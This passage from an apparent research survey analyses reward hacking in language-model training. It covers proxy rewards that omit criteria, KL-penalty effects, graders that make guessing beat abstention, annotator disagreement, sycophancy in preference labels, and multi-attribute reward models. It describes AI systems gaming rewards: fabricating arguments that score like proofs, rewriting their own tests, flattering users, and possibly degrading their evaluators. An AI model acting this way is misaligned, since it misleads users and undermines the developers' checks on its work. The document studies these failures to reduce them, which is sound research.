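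Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem, because such policies can still vary in every direction. But Skalse and colleagues proved that if only a finite set of policies is considered, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, assumed but not stated in their proof, that the policies must not all lie on one line, as they would if all were mixtures of the same two. It also derives the main impossibility theorem from a more general theory.

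A developer may care about only two policies, the one before training and the one after. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to such a pair, consisting of a reference policy and the policy that maximizes the proxy. The rewards are then hackable only if one policy does better than the other on the proxy but worse on the true reward, which is much closer to what people usually mean by reward hacking.

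### Draining the criteria that the score omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explained how an optimizer can end up at a bad policy. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The attributes compete for limited resources. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were not, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

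Suppose a model can put 12 units of effort into an answer, each criterion contributes the square root of the units spent on it, and the proxy omits accuracy.

| Accuracy | Completeness | Relevance | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises at every step. The true value rises at first, because the original answer neglected completeness and relevance, and then falls below its starting level. Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization curves with the same shape.

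The loss is limited here because an answer with no accuracy still earns credit for the other criteria. If each criterion contributed the logarithm of its units, the total would fall without limit as accuracy approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. They illustrated this with a recommender system in which ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being all matter. Whichever two attributes the designers scored, optimization eventually left total utility below its starting level.

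An incomplete proxy can be useful at first. In the first row of the table, another unit of effort adds value at a rate of about 0.35 for completeness or relevance and about 0.18 for accuracy, so the proxy counts the two criteria where effort adds the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a proxy chosen in this way improves true utility for small enough changes, provided the optimizer doesn't sacrifice omitted attributes without raising the proxy. At four units each, the three rates are equal and the guarantee no longer holds, so the developer has to stop optimizing or change the proxy.

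They also showed that the loss disappears if the optimizer must keep the omitted attributes constant. A KL penalty is a crude substitute, since it discourages all changes to the policy, whether or not they affect an omitted attribute.

The draining argument depends on attributes competing with each other, but an AI model that hasn't reached the limit of its abilities can improve on several at once. Better reasoning, for example, can make an answer both more accurate and more complete. The argument also concerns attributes left out of the score, and doesn't show that using a single number causes the problem. In the theoretical model, the person's true utility is also a single number, and optimizing it directly wouldn't drain anything the person would miss.

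### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who divides effort $t = (t_1,\dots,t_n)$ among several tasks. The employer sees noisy signals with average values $\mu(t)$ and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of $\alpha$ per unit of each signal. The worker therefore chooses $t$ to maximize

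$$\alpha^{\top}\mu(t) - C(t),$$

where $C(t)$ is the personal cost of the effort. If this cost depends only on total effort, a teacher who receives a bonus for test scores gains more from an hour of test preparation than from an hour spent encouraging curiosity, however small the bonus.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when good measures exist for some tasks. The case for rewarding a measurable task weakens as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure. A fixed wage works only if people do some work without a bonus. Similarly, a pretrained language model already gives fairly accurate and complete answers before anyone rewards it for them. It may therefore be better to optimize weakly against an incomplete score than to optimize strongly or not at all.

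*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the parallel between designing contracts and designing rewards. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the multi-task model into a claim about any trained AI system. Their main result uses four axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- Evaluation covers only $K$ of the $N$ dimensions.
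- The system's behavior responds to evaluation.
- The system has a finite amount of effort to divide.

They also assume that the system behaves as if it maximized a weighted sum of the qualities, with diminishing returns to effort on each. The weight on quality $i$ is

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if evaluation covers it,}\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not,}\end{cases}$$

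where $w_i$ is its true importance and $r_i$ its weight in the reward. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward drives behavior, as opposed to aims of the developer that the system has already absorbed.

Unscored qualities always have the lowest ratio of actual to true weight, so they receive less effort than they should. This follows from the four axioms and the behavioral assumption together, but they don't determine how large the shortfall is. Suppose there are 12 units of effort, three equally important criteria, square-root returns and $\lambda = 0.5$. Leaving accuracy unscored gives it a weight of 0.5 and the other two criteria a weight of 1 each. The system then puts 1.33 units into accuracy and 5.33 into each of the others, and true value falls from 6 to 5.77, or about 4%. At $\lambda = 1$ it would fall to 4.90, as in the last row of the table above.

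Wang and Huang propose predicting distortion before deployment from the ratio $D_i = \tilde w_i / w_i$, with a scored criterion receiving too much effort if its ratio is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. Their own model doesn't support that threshold. If the reward in the example gives the two scored criteria a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, their ratio is 0.95, but each still receives 5.27 units of effort, above the ideal 4. Whether a criterion receives too much or too little effort depends on how its ratio compares with those of the criteria it competes with.

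For agents that use tools, Wang and Huang add a fifth axiom: quality has at least one dimension for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. With $T$ tools, and a share $\alpha$ of pairs interacting, this gives

$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that evaluation covers approaches zero. How soon this matters depends heavily on $\alpha$, the share of tool pairs that interact. If developers have 100 tools and can afford five checks per tool, they could cover about 10% of the dimensions when every pair interacts, but about 84% when one pair in ten does.

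Hacking need not become steadily more severe as coverage falls, although Wang and Huang conclude that it does. Suppose there are 100 equally important criteria, with square-root returns and $\lambda = 0.5$, and each scored criterion has its true weight. Scoring 33 of them loses 5.7% of the achievable value, while scoring only one loses 0.5%, because a single scored criterion can draw little effort away from the other 99. The fifth axiom and the spending assumption support the claim about coverage, but the claim about severity needs a further assumption, such as that the system is driven almost entirely by its reward. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more tools and measuring its unscored qualities, but they leave that experiment to future work. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

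Wang and Huang's theorem is about the number of qualities that influence the reward. If a single score were the true weighted sum of all $N$ qualities, every quality would influence it in the right proportion, and their model would predict no distortion. But when they address the objection that a single evaluator could judge the agent's work as a whole, they count outputs instead, arguing that a single score covers one dimension however complex the evaluator is.

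### Different responses with the same score

In the proxy compression hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, blind spots arise because very different responses can receive the same score. For example, a flawed evaluator can score a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. Strong optimization then pushes the policy toward whichever kind of response earns the score more easily, and the blind spot can become permanent as the policy and evaluator adapt to each other.

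The best policy under the KL-penalized objective keeps two equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as the starting model, so equal scores alone don't shift it from proofs to fabrications. If the starting model fabricates nine arguments for every valid proof, that policy will too, although it may produce both far more often. When training does yield more fabrications than proofs, it is mostly because fabrications were more common in the starting model or are easier to learn.

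The hypothesis organizes a wide range of reported cases, from padded answers to agents that rewrite their own tests, but it isn't a theorem. Its three forces can combine in any proportion, so it is hard to think of a case that wouldn't fit. A more demanding test would be to hold the strength of optimization constant and check whether a score that distinguishes between more responses leads to less hacking.

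Right-or-wrong grading is simple enough to work out exactly what happens when two outcomes share a score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers graders that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better for any $p$ above 0, even for a random birthday with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. The problem here is that the grader, which considers only correctness, has two scores for three outcomes.

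A penalty for errors separates a wrong answer from an abstention. If an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. For 75%, the formula gives 3 points, although Kalai and colleagues print 2.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who choose models by such scores will tend to choose models that guess. The researchers also showed that next-word training produces errors of its own, especially about facts that rarely appear in the training text.

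The argument also applies to training when the grade is the reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 otherwise improved accuracy on short factual questions but entirely suppressed abstention. Adding a third reward value for abstention didn't automatically solve the problem, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which can remove the effect of how large the reward for abstaining is. In a group of seven wrong answers with a reward of 0 and one abstention with a reward of 0.1, the abstention's advantage is about 2.65, and it would be the same if its reward were 0.01 or 1. Early in training, when correct answers to hard questions are rare, this can push the model into abstaining on everything. It then stops learning because all its responses receive the same reward.

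More encouragingly, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a moderate reward for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty still commits the model to one balance between answering often and answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that one model can adjust to different thresholds. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method that has the model state its confidence along with its answer and rewards both correctness and calibration. Grading answers only as correct, wrong or abstained is still a simplification, since it treats a slightly wrong date and a dangerous dose as the same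 error.

### Limited optimization and additional criteria

Developers usually penalize drift from the starting policy and stop training before the proxy reaches its maximum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out what an imperfect proxy costs under a KL penalty. Let $\epsilon(x,y)$ be the proxy reward minus the gold reward, which in their analysis represents the user's preferences perfectly. Because the best policy multiplies starting probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, training on the proxy gives

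$$\pi_{\text{proxy}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{gold}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\epsilon(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An error that is the same for every response cancels out, but the effect of an error that favors some responses over others grows exponentially as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ shrinks.

Suppose that before training, a model gives an exploitative response 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one otherwise, and the proxy wrongly scores the exploit 3 points higher. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the exploit about 2% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.3$ it does so 96% of the time. A strong penalty can keep a rare exploit rare even if the score is still wrong. It offers less protection when the exploit is common. If the model started by giving the two responses equally often, it would give the exploit 95% of the time after training, even at $\beta = 1$.

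Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the resulting loss as growing exponentially, but it cannot exceed 1 if gold rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also proved an upper bound on the loss that is proportional to the typical size of the proxy's error on responses from the starting model. The constant in the bound can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest reward in absolute value. For $M = 1$, this is about 7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 5 billion at $\beta = 0.1$, so the bound guarantees almost nothing when the penalty is weak.

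The bound applies to errors from any source, including missing criteria, lost margins and limited data, but these errors need different remedies. Averaging several reward models reduces their independent mistakes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the result approaches what the models' average judgment would produce, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models. Averaging doesn't remove a bias the models share. If no labeler checked the dose of descaler, every reward model trained on those labels is likely to overlook it too. They also suggest collecting the strength of preferences, as Whitfill and Slocum did, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't limit the size of the proxy's error. Their experiments measured how efficiently different methods raise a given reward, and didn't test whether collecting preference strength would reduce hacking.

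Adding the missing criteria to the score addresses the problem more directly, but how much it helps depends on how much can be lost on the criteria still left out. If ten criteria matter equally, returns follow a square root, and the policy optimizes only the score, then scoring five criteria preserves 71% of the achievable value and scoring nine preserves 95%. If returns are logarithmic instead, scoring nine still allows an unlimited loss, because the policy devotes no resources to the tenth.

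Limiting the score's influence can keep the loss finite. In Wang and Huang's model, with logarithmic returns and nine of the ten criteria scored at their true weights, the loss is 0.18 when $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.6 when $\lambda = 0.99$, and it grows without bound only as $\lambda$ approaches 1.

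## What annotators' judgments lose in a single label: annotation studies

Adding a missing criterion to a score helps only if annotators can judge that criterion and the label records their judgment. Annotation studies test these conditions by collecting several judgments of the same responses, or the same judgment in different formats. They can show what a label omits or distorts, but they can't show what a model trained on it will do, because that also depends on the reward model, the optimizer and the responses the policy can produce.

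### How often annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed two public datasets that record each annotator's judgment separately. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people compared each pair, chose a winner or a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The paper treats the higher-rated response as the preferred one.

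Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.268 on MultiPref and 0.389 on HelpSteer2. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and the weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

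The agreement reported for published datasets is often much higher because their developers remove contested pairs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators compare pairs of HelpSteer2 responses on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. The raw verdicts had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar verdicts on each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, whose average verdict rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878. Much of this rise is automatic, since discarding verdicts that disagree increases agreement among the rest. The remaining 7,118 pairs have cleaner labels, but a reward model trained on them gets no examples of the cases that divided annotators most.

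Many datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers have to estimate agreement between annotators indirectly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. After training, the reward model still ranked 26% of pairs opposite to the human label. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched it both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model contradicted it both times. This suggests that many of the disputed labels are ambiguous or mistaken, although the two models could also share a bias.

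Agreement also varies by criterion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error and collected five sets of answers for 200 pairs of outputs. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for unjustified refusals. AC1 isn't comparable with kappa and tends to be high when errors are rare. Two people who each flagged a random 5% of outputs would score about 0.9, so the figure for refusals is weak evidence that people can identify them reliably.

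### Why annotators disagree, and what reward models make of it

Zhang and colleagues examined 50 contested pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and concluded that most disagreements reflected differences in taste or in how people read the request. Standard reward models instead treat disagreement as random noise around one correct verdict. Length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses in 14% and 24%. In about a fifth of cases, the two responses answered different but valid readings of the prompt. A single disagreement could have several causes. The percentages are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes.

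Someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a thorough one prefer different responses. A reward model trained on both votes could learn to give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small score gap identified contested pairs. They measured success as the chance that a model ranks a contested pair as more contested than an uncontested one, so guessing would give 0.5. Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whether they were trained on the majority label or on every individual label.

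The researchers then changed the reward model while keeping the labels the same. On HelpSteer2's ratings, a model that predicted one number per response scored 0.48 at identifying contested pairs. A model that predicted how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.65, and it was almost as accurate at choosing the preferred response (66%, against 68% for the single-number model). The ratings therefore contained some information about disagreement that the single-number model did not use.

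Collecting labels from language models instead of people doesn't avoid the problem, though Song describes a broad shift toward doing so. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge MultiPref pairs, it named a winner about as often in pairs where people disagreed (74%) as in pairs where they clearly agreed (73%).

### Confident errors

Comparing several people's labels for the same pair can reveal disagreement, but not an error that everyone missed. Hosking and colleagues compared overall ratings of 900 outputs with error checks by a separate group of crowdworkers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it by much less.

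For a further experiment with 1,500 outputs, they gave the language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 outputs themselves. After they excluded refusals, the share of outputs marked as factually wrong was:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
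| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors most often in the authoritative outputs, where crowdworkers found them least often. If the 300 outputs were split evenly among the five styles tested, each figure in the last column comes from at most 60 outputs, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between crowdworkers and researchers. The cautious outputs had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

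A separate label for accuracy wouldn't have solved this problem, because the crowdworkers were already answering a direct question about factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. Their overall impressions also affected their answers to specific questions. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response written for a different prompt, they correctly marked it as irrelevant but were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, despite instructions to judge facts independently of the prompt.

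An output's perceived assertiveness correlated with its overall rating (0.68), so training on such ratings might make models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that it does. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. But those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

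### Which qualities predict a preference

Even if individual labels don't record reasons, a large set of them can reveal which qualities people tend to favor. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted

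$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is $1$ if response A has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if B does and $0$ if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the labels imply for that feature.

This formula predicted 71.3% of held-out preferences, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. People also favored truthful responses, other things being equal, and no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. The labels therefore encouraged truthfulness but also, to some extent, sycophancy, the tendency to seek approval by telling users what they want to hear.

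Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and Sharma and colleagues' regression didn't separate those cases from ones where the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, the model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

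| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. Among the rest, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the case that annotators simply like flattery. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for invalid moral or interpersonal claims.

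The datasets also differ in who judged the responses. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers acting as users, Chatbot Arena collected votes from actual users, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values. The prompts and responses differed too, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these differences mattered. The researchers note that even preferring a response that rightly agrees with the user carries a risk, because the label doesn't record that the user was right. A reward model could learn from it that agreement is good in general.

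What people favor also depends on the task. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used automatic tools to measure which qualities were associated with human preferences in three datasets. For summaries, the strongest associations were with matching the source's intent and formality, which scored about 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, while new wording had a slightly negative score. Priorities differed in the other two datasets, which covered academic advice and answers based on documents.

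### Ratings and rankings that contradict each other

People may judge the same responses differently depending on whether they rate or compare them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate responses individually from 1 to 7 and another group compare the same responses in 500 pairs. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59% of the pairs. Most of these disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other, but in 14% of all pairs the response with the higher rating lost the comparison.

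Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, which weakens this as evidence of a format effect. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement within the comparison format, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons by the same rule gives 63.1%. Changing both the format and the annotators therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotators alone. There may still be some format effect, because the 63.1% compares the combined verdicts of two groups, which should be steadier than the single annotator's verdict used for the 62.7%.

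Ratings and preferences matched much better in HelpSteer2-Preference, where the difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the graded preference. Annotators gave both judgments in the same task, which probably encouraged consistency, and the figures come from averaged and filtered annotations. Comparisons still added information, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

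The evaluation format can also affect which reward model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to choose the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with a reference model's, those chosen by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1% of the time and those chosen by the ratings-trained one won 39.2%. When people rated the responses individually, the two reward models did almost equally well.

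### What richer labels add and what they cost

Recording how strongly someone prefers a response is a small addition to an ordinary comparison. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested two ways of using the strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta r),$$

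where $\Delta r$ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The margin version pushes for a wider gap when the preference is stronger, while the scaled version gives strong preferences more weight. On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. Starting from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings raised the scaled version to 93.7, so the two formats were somewhat complementary.

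Allowing ties lets annotators say they have no preference, but developers often discard that answer. Bansal and colleagues left ties out when training their comparison-based reward model, although GPT-3.5 had called 47% of pairs equal. HelpSteer2-Preference didn't allow ties, to make annotators look harder at small differences. That may produce more careful judgments, but it also forces people who see no difference to choose a winner.

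Ordinal feedback records the order of responses but not how far apart they are. It includes ordinary comparisons and rankings of longer lists. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* notes that longer lists are harder to rank and that few public datasets keep full rankings. The same survey found that written comments are a good guide to the strength of a preference. In HelpSteer3, Nvidia's later dataset, comments supplied about 0.89 bits of information about strength beyond what the choice of winner revealed, and almost none when the researchers shuffled them among annotators. Some of that information may come from annotators restating their scores in words.

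HelpSteer2 keeps criteria separate by having annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An annotator could rate Answer B in the coffee-machine example low on correctness and still rate it as helpful. A reward model trained on all five attributes scored 92.4 on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0 of one trained on helpfulness alone. But RewardBench tests only whether a model scores the better response higher, not how well it predicts the other attributes.

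Finer labels can be more expensive or slower to collect, depending on the judgment required. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for overall ratings of a pair of outputs and £0.60 for checking the same pair for errors. Whitfill and Slocum's payment judgments took only slightly longer than ordinary comparisons. A fixed list of criteria can also change the judgment it is meant to explain. Hosking and colleagues found that the listed errors were more closely related to overall ratings when people checked for those errors before rating than when a separate group rated the outputs without seeing the list. Annotators may therefore give less weight to qualities the designer left off the list.

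Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, instead took the criteria from annotators' own comments, using a language model to turn HelpSteer3's written feedback into yes-or-no labels, such as "includes inline comments: no" for code. They chose yes or no because people interpret the steps of a scale differently, especially on narrow criteria such as conciseness. The model also had to quote the words that supported each label. Three volunteers checked 126 of the labels, and their majority judgment matched the model's label 88.9% of the time, although they agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.447).

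The method produced 1,414 distinct criteria after discarding most of the labels. The researchers dropped the 13.8% of labels that said a criterion was only partly met, because words such as "slightly" mean different things to different people. They also kept a criterion only if every other annotator of the same response had raised a similar one, which reduced about 1.2 million labels to 100,000. This filter guards against one person's mistake or peculiar taste, but it would also remove a warning about the wrong dose of descaler if only one annotator had noticed the error.

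## Do reward models trained on several criteria resist exploitation?

Even when annotators judge a criterion correctly, the reward model may not learn to use it. It is trained only to rank the responses in its dataset, and a few simple features, such as length, may be enough for that. Optimization then produces responses unlike those in the dataset, and the same features can no longer indicate quality reliably in some of these cases. Researchers have tested whether training on several criteria makes a reward model harder to exploit, mostly by optimizing against it and checking the result with a second, more trusted model.

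### Over-optimization with perfectly consistent labels

The over-optimization experiment by Gao and colleagues isolates the errors that a reward model adds. Their gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model built for InstructGPT, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They always labeled the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, so the labels contained no careless mistakes or disagreement. The gold reward was also a single number, so merging several criteria into one score can't explain the over-optimization.

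Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a different curve from the one for best-of-$n$:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a lower $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, which delays the peak and raises it. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and increases the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

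More labels helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but didn't over-optimize more. An explicit KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

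Gao and colleagues describe several ways a proxy reward can fail. In one, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, so selecting high-scoring responses partly selects for high noise. If the noise has a quarter of the gold reward's variance, about 80% of any rise in the proxy would be a rise in gold reward. Under their assumptions, this kind of noise slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it, so it can't explain the fall. They mainly attribute the fall to responses outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

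A reward model can therefore fail to capture a criterion that influenced the labels. Training it to predict each criterion separately might prevent this, since length alone predicts correctness poorly. More ordinary labels might also prevent it. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a training run into $k$ rounds, each with a proxy trained on fresh comparisons, would raise the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that distances add up across rounds.

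Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Correcting the training objective for length didn't reduce the problem and may have made it worse.

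### Training preference and attribute scores together

The closest test of whether extra criteria help comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Their reward model has one language-model backbone, which turns a prompt and response into a vector $h(x,y)$, and two sets of output weights. The first, $w$, gives an ordinary preference score. The second, $V$, predicts HelpSteer2's five attribute ratings, such as correctness and verbosity. Training minimizes the sum of two losses,

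$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w^\top h(x,y_w) - w^\top h(x,y_l)\big)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|V^\top h(x,y) - a\big\|^2,$$

where $a$ is the list of human attribute ratings. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalizes wrong predictions of the ratings. Because both terms adjust the backbone, learning the attributes can change the preference score.

The preference labels came from Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 pairs, and the attribute ratings from HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that were also in Skywork80K, so the joint model was trained on more ratings than an ordinary reward model but no additional text. They used Google's small gemma-2B model for both the reward models and the policy. To test the reward models on unfamiliar prompts, they used a different dataset, Unified-Feedback. They trained policies with PPO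 on 20,000 of its prompts, without a KL penalty. They ran best-of-$n$ on another 1,000, with $n$ up to 405 (a KL divergence of about 5). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on all of Unified-Feedback provided the gold reward.

They compared the joint model with several alternatives. One was ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which scores quality and length separately and then trains the policy on quality alone. Another, GRM, also trains the reward model to keep generating text. A third combined the scores of separately trained preference and attribute models. The table shows how the gold reward changed as optimization continued.

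| Reward model | PPO | Best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell |
| Separate preference and attribute models | Rose steadily | Rose, but less than with a plain preference model |
| Joint model | Rose most | Rose most |

Scoring length separately was therefore not enough to stop hacking under PPO, but adding attribute scores helped. The separate attribute model was weak, though. In another of the experiments, a gemma-2B model trained only on HelpSteer2's attributes scored 55.8 on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50. Averaging such a model's scores with those of a better one can easily make the result worse, as it did under best-of-$n$. The separate models still beat ODIN and GRM under best-of-$n$, so a plain preference model must have beaten both too.

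The joint model worked about as well when the policy received only the preference score as when it received an average of the preference and attribute scores. The benefit therefore came mostly from training the backbone on the attributes. With the preference score alone, the optimizer still maximized a single number from the output trained on binary labels.

Zhang and colleagues also used the joint model's attribute scores to track how the policies changed during PPO. When the reward was a plain preference model, complexity and verbosity rose while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's prediction that optimization will reduce whatever the proxy omits. When the reward was the joint model's preference score, all five attributes rose. This second result is weaker evidence because the reward and the attribute scores shared a backbone, so both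 could reflect the same mistakes.

### How far the result goes

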